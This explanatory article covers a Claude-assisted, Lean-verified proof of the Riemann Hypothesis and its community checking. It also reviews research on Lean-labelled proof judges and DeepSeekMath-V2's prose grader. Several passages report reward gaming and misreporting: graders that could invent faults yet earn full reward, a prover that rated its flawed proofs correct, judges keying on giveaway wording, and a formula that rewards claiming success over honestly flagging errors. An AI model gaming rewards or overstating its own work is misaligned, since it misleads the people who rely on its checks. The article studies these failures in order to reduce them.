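The work ran from 6 October to 16 November, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. It is less clear when they started using Lean. Alpöge writes that he and Claude have "also formalized" the arguments, which suggests that they found the main ideas in ordinary mathematics first. But unless Claude wrote Lean much faster than it had for Fermat's Last Theorem, it was already formalizing while parts of the argument were still missing. Anthropic says that Claude wrote the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof in 11 days, and at that rate this proof's 17.5 million lines would take about 15 days. Alpöge dates the discovery to the night of 15 November, as Mint (2026) reports, and he released the finished code five days later.

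### A statement that was already in the library

Since nobody could read the proof, everything depended on whether its last line was really the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of it some 20 months earlier, and that statement was part of Mathlib. Split into two definitions to make it easier to read, it amounts to this:

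```lean
def IsTrivialZero (s : ℂ) : Prop :=
  ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)

def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    ¬ IsTrivialZero s → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The condition that *s* is not 1 excludes the only point where the zeta function is undefined. Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there, which isn't zero, so the condition is unnecessary but harmless.

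Alpöge and Claude did not help write this statement, so they couldn't have adjusted it to suit their proof. The remaining risk is that `riemannZeta` is not the zeta function. That is unlikely, because mathematicians have used the definition in other proofs. Loeffler and Stoll's project, for example, included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes unless all its terms share a factor. Mathlib also contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the infinite sum wherever the real part is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so somebody who doubts the definition can check these two short theorems instead.

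An episode from May 2025 shows what can happen without an agreed statement. A newcomer to Lean's Zulip forum announced a `sorry`-free formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis (González 2025, *MENTA v6*). Five minutes later, a reader quoted a comment in the code that labelled its zeta function a stub.

Mathlib's definition covers only one of the five theorems at the head of Alpöge's library. The other four include the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The announcement calls this claim the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Somebody had to read the other four statements afresh. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to such a reading, which gives all five Lean statements and explains why they have the intended meaning.

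### A day of checking

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard published a list of questions to ask about any proof somebody claims to have checked in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the formal statement, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

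Andrew Sutherland of MIT began working through the checks within hours and logged each result. These are the main entries from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check | Result | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | 175,187 files, no errors | 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | no rejections | about 18:17 |
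| Run nanoda on the exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | accepted in just over 3 minutes | 21:19 |
| Compare the five theorems with a separate file of statements | all five match | 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean on every compiled file | all accepted, five after a higher time limit | about 21:55 |
| Run Lean's kernel on the exported proof | still running | – |

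Compiling is the first check, but it proves little by itself, since DeepSeek's bogus Putnam proofs compiled too. Sutherland also listed the axioms that the five theorems depend on and found only Lean's three standard ones, so none of the theorems relies on a `sorry`.

He then confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files he had used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. A doctored copy of Mathlib could define `riemannZeta` as something easier while the statement of the hypothesis looked the same. The comparison of statements guards against a similar trick in Alpöge's own files. It uses a reference file that imports only Mathlib and gives the five theorems with `sorry` in place of proofs.

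The exported proof is a 62-gigabyte file of plain data. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, gave no verdict on it because they did not support one of its type definitions. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the file.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, answers all four of Buzzard's questions in the proof's favor and expresses "full confidence" in it. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and produced the same export. The statement lists Lean's official kernel and con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the export. According to iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), Sutherland's run of the Lean kernel was still unfinished on 22 November, so the communities must have relied on someone else's run.

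Four months earlier, the false Collatz disproof had passed two checkers with different bugs. Con-leche and con-ron guard against such bugs more directly than another ordinary checker would, because each has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. Users still have to trust their compilers and computers. Alpöge announced his result a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which gave outsiders a reason to be suspicious, but none of these checks required them to believe him or the company.

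No referee could have checked the proof, since reading it at 1,000 lines a day would take 48 years. It was also too long to trust unchecked. If an author had a 99.99% chance of getting each file right, the chance of getting all 175,187 right would be about one in 40 million.

### Masullo's 940 pages

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same generalized hypothesis. According to Understanding AI, Masullo wrote it without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before, but had not finished writing it up.

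Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Masullo himself was describing the draft as far from ready by 25 November. Nobody had accepted it as a proof or shown that its problems were beyond repair.

A referee who finds a gap in a long proof on paper has to ask whether the author can fill it, and the answer may take months, as it did for Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean doesn't permit such a gap in a finished proof, so the checkers could check a proof with nearly 20,000 lines for every page of Masullo's draft. But the people who ran them on Alpöge's proof learned from the result only that the theorem is true, which most number theorists already believed, while a reader who gives up on page 400 of Masullo's draft has at least learned some mathematics.

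In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, thought Vakil had made a mistake by posting the draft, because doing so gave Masullo the implicit backing of the society's president and let the press describe a battle between humans and machines.

### From 17.5 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge expected much shorter arguments to follow. He had joked about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which many newspapers took literally. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he said the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

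Volunteers began to trim the proof's code at once. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that one project found the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including whole theories that Mathlib had never contained. Removing code that the theorem did not use would have cut the total by only about 8%, and that project's trimmed version never compiled. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) records that a larger community effort had cut the library by about a fifth by 26 November.

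Anthropic had overtaken them the day before, when its researcher Luke Sernau released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable one has about 300,000 lines plus extensive comments. Claude wrote all of it, with people suggesting directions. Sernau said he unfolded the definitions until the proof was one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and folded it up again. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed a detour involving Vandiver's conjecture, another old problem in number theory.

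Rubinstein checked the compact edition on 26 November using Comparator, which ran Lean's own kernel in two modes along with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It accepted all five theorems after five hours. The check also covers the entries that Sutherland's record had left open. The statements are identical to the originals, so anyone who still worries about something hidden in the 17.5 million lines can rely on the short proof instead.

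At 1,000 lines a day, the compact edition would take a reader about 11 weeks. Referees have spent longer on other proofs, so length alone no longer keeps people from reading it. As of late November, no mathematician had read it all the way through. The proof had also nearly stopped shrinking. Dehaye, a mathematician working on his own shorter version, counted more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition by 27 November, which had reduced the number of definitions and theorems behind the result by only 1.5%.

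### Toward an explanation

Rubinstein is also writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the Riemann Hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over prime powers and two estimates, which it proves from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to 13 numbered hypotheses and proves none of them. The draft is a prose version of a Lean file that compiles with 13 uses of `sorry`. It shows how the argument fits together, but the reader has to trust Lean for the proofs of the hypotheses.

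AI systems helped write the guide, so somebody will also have to confirm that it describes the proof Lean checked. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper turned out to differ from its Lean proof.

Few of the mathematicians who commented doubted the theorem. Even before the joint statement, James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent", according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Their reservations were about the value of a certificate without an explanation. Calegari tells his students that the goal is understanding, and that mathematics is not a race to be first "by button pressing". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called a Lean certificate the strongest check there is, but Torres reports that he expects distilling the ideas to take years.

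Terence Tao had told an interviewer in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Many papers already assumed the hypothesis, so mathematicians were not waiting for a proof to use it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile hopes that a proof people understand will be "something like a Rosetta Stone", linking branches of mathematics that so far match only in part, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

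With the proof certified, mathematicians can search for an explanation without risking years on a proof that turns out to be wrong. The results that depended on the zeros of the zeta function or of Dirichlet L-functions are also theorems now, whether or not anybody understands why they are true.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute will consider a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. Alpöge has said he intends to write the argument up properly. Even if he had published it the same week, the institute could not have awarded the prize before late 2028.

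### Where the ability came from

The proof shows that exact checking can work on a famous problem that had no known solution. It is much weaker evidence about the value of training a model with feedback from a checker. AlphaProof and the DeepSeek provers were trained with feedback from Lean, and their developers explained how. Little is public about how Anthropic trained Claude, and Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version he used. Rewards from Lean may have been central to Claude's training or may have contributed nothing to its ability to find the argument.

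An earlier result by an unreleased version of Claude is a small clue, because the model seems to have found the mathematics in ordinary language before it was translated into Lean. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the model, when asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, had failed but had found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, then studied the argument while Claude and another employee formalized it in Lean.

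The idea to use a chain of √*X* theta lifts also looks more like ordinary mathematical reasoning than like a choice of Lean tactic. But a model probably needs a great deal of practice with Lean to write 17.5 million lines that compile, and the simplest way to provide that practice is to reward code that Lean accepts. An outcome reward might be enough, though, and Anthropic has published nothing about the proof that suggests it rewarded single steps.

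Lean could have helped during the work even if it played no part in training. Once a file compiles, Claude can build on its theorems without rechecking them. Over 175,187 files, this may have mattered more than any training reward, because one false foundational lemma could have invalidated everything that depended on it.

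## Whether Lean's rewards carry over to reasoning in ordinary language

Lean's rewards apply only to Lean code, but Alpöge and Claude seem to have found the main ideas of their proof in ordinary mathematical language first. Developers can use Lean to improve that kind of reasoning only indirectly, either by using its verdicts to train a model that judges proofs written in prose, or by rewarding a model for Lean proofs and hoping that its reasoning in prose improves too. Experiments support using Lean to train judges, although the labels are noisy. There is much less evidence that rewards for Lean proofs improve a model's own reasoning in prose, and in the closest test the model got worse.

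### Labeling prose with Lean

*LeanPRM*, which researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and other universities published in October 2026, starts from about 17,800 theorem statements. For each one, a Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean line that carries it out. The model writes the whole proof in one go without seeing Lean's response, because otherwise it would repair the mistakes that the researchers want to label.

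Lean then checks the lines in order. If one fails, a language model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. If only the code is wrong, the model may repair the line once, and Lean checks the proof again. If the whole proof compiles, the model checks whether the prose and the Lean lines describe the same mathematics. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later steps count as incorrect. Kim and Yun applied the same rule to tactics.

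One theorem in the corpus says that for every *k* ≥ 2 and every bound *N*, some number *n* greater than *N* divides the sum of the *k*-th powers of its own divisors. Claude's attempt got these labels:

| Step | What the prose says | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix an arbitrary bound *N* | correct |
| 2 | Try *n* = 1 | correct |
| 3 | Two things remain to show: 1 > *N*, and the divisibility | correct |
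| 4 | Check that 1 > *N* | incorrect |
| 5 | The sum is 1, and 1 divides 1 | incorrect |

Step 2 guarantees that the proof will fail, as `exists 6` did in the earlier example, but it counts as correct because a proof may try any candidate. Step 5 is true and counts as incorrect only because it follows the error. The text of step 4 also describes the step as "the weak point of this attempted construction", which gives the mistake away. The researchers removed proofs whose failing step contained words such as "invalid" that revealed the error, but this one remained. A judge trained on many such proofs could learn to look for this kind of wording.

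### Scoring the judge

The judge sees only the theorem and the prose, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Let *R*_c be the share of the correct steps that it labels correct, and *R*_i the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a proof that contains an error, its reward is

$$r = 0.7\,R_c R_i + 0.3\cdot[\text{verdict is right}],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not. For a proof without errors, the judge gets the 0.7 only if it labels every step correct.

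The researchers' main example is a six-step algebra proof in which step 5 claims, without giving a reason, that conjugating *x* by *y* leaves *x* unchanged. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore incorrect. A judge that flags only step 6 gets 0.65, and the formula gives the other rewards:

| Steps flagged | *R*_c | *R*_i | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | right | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | right | 0.825 |
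| 6 | 1 | 1/2 | right | 0.65 |
| all six | 0 | 1 | right | 0.30 |
| none | 1 | 0 | wrong | 0 |

A judge that gives every step the same label scores low because the formula multiplies the two shares. Flagging one step too early lowers the score less here than flagging one step too late, because four steps are correct and only two are incorrect.

### Lean's labels against human labels

The finished corpus has 10,634 proofs, of which 6,370 are correct. It contains 152,005 labeled steps, none of them labeled by humans. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, for 500 updates of GRPO. They trained another copy in the same way on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels that OpenAI paid people to write.

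| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM's own | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 81.8 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.5 |

The benchmarks use different measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The score on LeanPRM's own benchmark is the share of 200 proofs in which the judge labels every step correctly. Results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are stronger evidence because people assessed the proofs in them. On these two, training on Lean's labels beats training on human labels by more than 9 points. Answers in the wrong format count as errors, which is probably why the untrained model does worse than guessing on Hard2Verify. So part of the gain over that model comes from learning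 the format.

On ProcessBench, the Lean-trained judge is barely better than the untrained model and 8 points behind the one trained on human labels. The researchers give two reasons. The benchmark's short solutions come from the same distribution as those in PRM800K. Lean also rejects any step without adequate justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A judge trained by Lean may therefore object too early. During a longer training run, objections before the first error marked in the benchmark rose from 158 to 379. The rise fits this explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the early objections were reasonable.

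The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Lean. The corpus consists of proofs, while PRM800K consists mostly of solutions that lead to a short answer, so the gain on Hard2Verify may come from practice on proofs. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't train a judge on the same proofs labeled by a language model. Without that control, some of the gain may come from Claude, which wrote the proofs and sorted the failures.

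As another control, they trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to solve problems in ordinary language, with a reward for the right answer. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it was no better at judging proofs than the untrained model.

In a practical test, the researchers had the judge choose among 16 attempts at each of 30 olympiad problems. It picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the judge trained on human labels. The gain is small, and a model rewarded when this judge accepts its proofs could easily learn to write wrong proofs that pass. The commercial models were much better judges on most of the benchmarks without any special training, so the results show that Lean's labels can improve a weak judge but don't show whether they would improve a strong one.

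### Sound steps marked wrong

Before filtering the corpus, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs without seeing the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

The difference comes from what Lean's two verdicts mean. A mathematical claim *S* has a formal proof if

$$\exists\,p:\ \text{Lean accepts } p \text{ as a proof of } S.$$

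If Lean accepts one *p*, this is settled, except for whether the prose says the same thing as *S*. A rejection leaves the question open because another *p* might work, as in the earlier case of the misnamed lemma. Acceptance can also be misleading, because the researchers did not filter Claude's Lean lines for `sorry`, which lets Lean accept an unfinished proof. They later found one training proof labeled correct that contained it.

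The language model that read Lean's error messages had sorted the failures into six mathematical and four formal classes. In a further audit, Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of several classes. It judged 77% to 93% of the steps in the formal classes to be sound, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was formal, 35.8% of the incorrect ones. But in each of the two largest mathematical classes, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, it judged 13 of 30 steps to be sound. These two classes account for about half of the errors left after the filter, so if the samples are representative, the first flagged step is sound in more than a fifth of the remaining "incorrect" proofs. That estimate relies on a single Claude model, which may overlook the kinds of mistakes that other Claude models make.

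The same procedure labeled the 200 test proofs in LeanPRM's benchmark, so a judge can score well there by predicting where Claude's Lean code will fail. Four commercial models all gave verdicts that differed from the labels on the same 26 proofs. The paper presents one of these proofs as a success for a longer-trained version of its judge. The problem is to show that any 1,985 different positive integers whose prime factors are all below 26 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power.

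There are nine such primes. Each can appear an odd or an even number of times in a number's factorization, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. Among any 513 of the numbers, two have the same pattern, and their product is a square. Step 5 of Claude's proof sets such a pair aside and repeats the argument with the rest, which yields at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs from *n* numbers. Lean rejected the line for this step, and the corpus labels it an unjustified assumption, although the argument looks complete in prose.

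The Lean line made a different claim, identifying each pair by the square root of its product. Two pairs can share a root, since 2 × 18 and 3 × 12 both equal 36. This mistake appears in the prose only in step 6, which counts roots instead of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first flagged an error at step 6, and the benchmark marked them wrong.

Developers could make the rejections more reliable by having a strong prover retry the claim or try to prove its negation, as AlphaProof does with whole statements. A proof of the negation would show that the step is false. But steps that are true but badly justified would still require judgment.

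This matters for unsolved problems, which the researchers did not test. Nearly all their theorems came from two existing formal collections. In the corpus, 94% of the proofs from the easier collection are correct, but only 25% of those from the harder one are. On an open problem, almost every attempt would fail somewhere, so most of the labels from the first failure onwards would depend on rejections, which are less reliable than acceptances. The labels on the steps before the failure would still be good.

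### A judge trained only on formal steps

The judge in *LeanPRM* was trained on prose and judged prose, so it didn't need to transfer anything from a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that transfer directly in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. They trained two small models on 40,000 formal steps, half of them wrong, and then had the models judge mathematics in ordinary language. The steps came from logic exercises and from formal proofs about school word problems. The researchers checked them with Isabelle and Z3, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

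In simple logic, any step that Z3 rejects is invalid. Suppose the premises are that *A* implies *B*, that *B* implies *C*, and that *A* holds. If a step claims that *C* follows from *B* and "*A* implies *B*", Z3 searches for a case where both are true and *C* is false. It finds one, with *A* and *B* true and *C* false, which proves the step invalid. A failed Lean tactic provides no such counterexample.

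Both judges became better at finding errors in ordinary language after training only on formal steps. Kamoi and colleagues measured how often a judge scores a correct step higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. On ProcessBench, this rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5 7B. When the judges chose the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose by less than 2 points. The comparison is with models without this training, so the judges may partly have learned what it means to label a step, which any labeled steps could have taught them.

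### What happens to a prover's prose

It is harder to show that rewards for Lean proofs make a model reason better in prose. Few published experiments bear on this, and none of those below isolates the effect of the rewards. In the closest, *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025), Liang, Song and colleagues gave ordinary mathematics problems to a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover and to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the general mathematical model that Kimina-Prover's developers had started from.

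| Test | Before Lean training | After Lean training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, one attempt | 83.6% | 78.7% |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.7% | 11.0% |
| AIME 2024, 4 attempts | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| AIME 2024, 8 attempts | 43.3% | 32.0% |
| AIME 2024, 16 attempts | 46.7% | 40.9% |

The prover did worse on every test. Liang and colleagues attribute this to rewards that depend only on whether Lean accepts the proof, but the experiment can't show that. Heavy training on any narrow task can weaken other skills, and the experiment didn't include a copy of the base model trained equally long on something other than Lean. This version of Kimina-Prover is also a distilled model, trained to imitate a larger prover, so Lean's rewards shaped it only indirectly. It also needed special prompting to answer in prose at all, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from worse mathematics.

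Another specialized prover lost almost all of its ability to use outside software, then recovered most of it. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, studied the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained on 1.8 million formal examples. Its base model wrote correct requests to outside software 89.4% of the time, while the prover almost never did. After further training on just 100 examples of searching Mathlib during a Lean proof, the prover's score on general requests rose to 83.8%, so the earlier training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. The prover already failed to use its tools before reinforcement learning, so imitating formal proofs was enough to cause the loss.

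Using software tools is not mathematical reasoning, but Kimina-Prover's losses may be partly of the same kind. A model tested immediately after Lean training may score poorly because it has stopped using an ability it still has.

One result appears to contradict this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, used a Kimina prover to answer math questions written in ordinary language. They turned a question such as "find the smallest *C*" into the Lean statement that a smallest *C* exists, and gave the prover both. The prover worked out the answer in prose before writing any Lean, and a general model extracted the answer from that prose. With 16 attempts per question, this pipeline solved 89.8% of the MATH-500 benchmark and 84.3% of a set of problems from the AMC, a high-school contest. Qwen3-8B, a general model working alone, solved 85.2% and 79.5%.

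Much of the gain did not come from the prover, since the pipeline still reached 88.3% and 80.7% without it. The prover added about 7 correct answers on the 500 problems and 3 on the 83 AMC problems. The prover's developers also started from a model other than Qwen3-8B, and Wang and colleagues cut off all answers at 8,192 tokens, which disadvantages a model that reasons at length. On the problems that only the pipeline solved, Qwen3-8B typically got stuck in a loop and gave no valid answer.

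Developers can also try to prevent the loss. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover trained on a mixture of Lean proofs and general material, including ordinary conversation, science and coding. Its developers say its informal reasoning is comparable to that of their general model. If so, the mixture would be a good safeguard, but this wouldn't show that the Lean proofs improved anything.

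### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

The best reason to expect transfer is that provers often plan in prose. The Kimina prover in Wang and colleagues' experiment solved the prose question first even when the Lean statement did not match it. If training rewards accepted proofs, it reinforces the plan as well as the code. Checking a proof in Lean is also stricter than comparing a final answer with a known one.

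Lean checks only the code, so rewarding DeepSeek's proof of the 1992 olympiad problem would also have reinforced the wrong equation in its plan.

The code may also do work that a person would do by thinking. In one contest problem, three consecutive positive integers have a product equal to 8 times their sum, and the task is to show that their squares add up to 77. In prose, one can call the middle number *m*, so the product is *m*(*m*² − 1) and the sum is 3*m*. Then *m*² − 1 = 24, so *m* = 5, and the squares of 4, 5 and 6 add up to 77. Liang and colleagues print a solution by Kimina-Prover that shows the smallest number is at most 6 and uses Lean's `omega` tactic to check each possibility. Lean accepts this proof, and it earns the same reward as the short argument would. But a model rewarded for such proofs gets no practice in finding the short argument, and it can't call `omega` when it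 works in prose.

The habit is worse on harder problems. Kim and Yun's model had answered the first problem of the 2019 olympiad with nine useless substitutions, and DeepSeek's largest prover did much the same with dozens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, proposed useful lemmas, including *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) − *f*(0), which leads to the solution. Comparing two different models on one problem can't show that Lean's rewards caused the difference, although Liang and colleagues believe they did. Their own system doesn't depend on those rewards carrying over to ordinary language, because Gemini states the lemmas and a small DeepSeek prover proves them. The prover tended to leave proved lemmas unused and start from scratch, so general models also had to assemble the final proofs. The system solved five olympiad problems that, as far as the researchers knew, no open prover had solved.

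Formal and informal arguments may also call for different skills. *FormalMATH* (2025) reports that a model did better at writing Lean proofs when it reasoned for itself than when it was given a prose solution. One of the paper's problems is to show that no integers satisfy *x*³ + *y*⁴ = 7. A person might note that cubes leave remainders of 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12 on division by 13, that fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9, and that no remainder from the first list adds to one from the second to give 7 modulo 13. A Lean proof has to make each of those cases explicit, and prose outlines tend to leave out such details. A model could get better at supplying them without getting better at choosing a useful modulus such as 13.

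Gains from training can fail to transfer even when no formal language is involved. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects.

Developers can avoid the problem of transfer by using Lean to check answers written in ordinary language. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a model answers a question in ordinary language, other models translate the question and answer into Lean and check the translation, and a prover tries to prove the result. A successful proof supports the answer without an answer key. But it doesn't check the steps that led to the answer, and a failed attempt may mean only that the prover was too weak.

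### An experiment that would decide it

A better experiment would start from one base model that can write both prose and Lean. The developers would train several copies on the same problems, all with known answers, and with the same amount of computing:

| Copy | What it writes | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | a Lean proof of the known answer | Lean's acceptance |
| Random | a Lean proof of the known answer | nothing in particular: the rewards are random |
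| Imitation | a Lean proof of the known answer | no rewards; it copies accepted proofs |
| Prose | an ordinary solution | the right answer |

All four copies and the untrained model would then solve new problems in prose, and mathematicians would grade the reasoning without knowing which model wrote it. If the Lean copy did better than the untrained model, the random copy and the imitation copy, its improvement would come from Lean's verdicts and not merely from practice with formal mathematics. Comparing it with the prose copy would show whether Lean's rewards are worth the effort compared with ordinary ones. A fifth copy, rewarded for single tactics, would test whether step rewards improve the reasoning further.

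Every copy should take the test before and after the same short refresher in prose. Chung and colleagues' results suggest that a model could do badly before the refresher and well after it. That would mean Lean training had changed its habits more than its ability.

The developers would also need several training runs and far more problems than the existing studies used. Each model would have to attempt roughly 2,800 problems, compared with the 30 in AIME 2024, for the developers to reliably detect a gain of 3 percentage points when models solve about 80% of them. Somewhat fewer would be enough if all the models attempted the same problems.

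## DeepSeekMath-V2: verifying proofs without a formal language

If rewards for Lean code don't reliably improve a model's reasoning in prose, a developer can try rewarding the prose itself, which requires a way to grade it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek, the company behind DeepSeek-Prover, trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language and then used the grades to train a prover. The method uses no proof assistant and gives the grader no reference solutions.

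### Grading a proof and checking the complaints

The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

The first grades came from people. The developers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for contest mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times, and mathematical experts scored a random sample. Training then rewarded the grader for giving a score *s*′ close to the expert's score *s*:

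$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

A grader can earn this reward without finding the real error. If an expert gave a proof 0, the grader could report a fault that doesn't exist, give the proof 0 as well, and receive the full reward. So experts also scored the grader's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults in a report are real and justify the score. The grader's reward became

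$$R_{\text{grader}}=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where the first factor is 0 if the report lacks a required part. An invented fault now lowers the reward even when the score is right. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the grader for scoring well with the meta-verifier, so the real improvement may be smaller.

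### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The prover started as a copy of the trained grader. Even so, when DeepSeek asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. The developers therefore made the assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof and then a report on it, including its own score *s*′. If *s* is the grader's score for the proof, and both parts have the right format, the reward is

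$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}.$$

*R*_meta is now the quality of the prover's report on itself. If that is perfect, the rewards are:

| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

This lets the model learn from problems it can't solve. Suppose eight attempts all contain fatal errors, and the model acknowledges them in four of its reports. With Lean's outcome reward, the model would learn nothing from these attempts under GRPO, which DeepSeek also used here. With DeepSeekMath-V2's reward, the four attempts with honest reports get up to 0.24 each and the others get 0. The model learns to recognize a failed proof, though not how to write a successful one.

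The second row shows a weakness in the formula, which depends on the grader's score rather than on whether the proof is right, and so rewards honesty only when the grader is right. If the prover finds a real error that the grader missed and scores its own proof 0, its reward is at most 0.76, when claiming success could have earned it 1.

### Later grades without people

As the prover improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek automated the grading by running the grader many times on each new proof. When a run reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times, and the report is confirmed if most of those checks agree with it. If enough confirmed reports give the lowest score the proof received from any run, that score becomes its label. If no run has a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them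 to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures.

Running the grader repeatedly helps if it detects a flaw some of the time. If one run has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that 64 independent runs all miss it is about 0.1%. But if the grader never detects that kind of error, extra runs don't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

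### Gold-medal results in prose

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek used a search in which the same model writes and grades the proofs. It starts with 64 proofs and grades each one 64 times. The model then rewrites the best proofs, using some of the reports on their faults. This continues until a proof passes all 64 gradings, or for at most 16 rounds.

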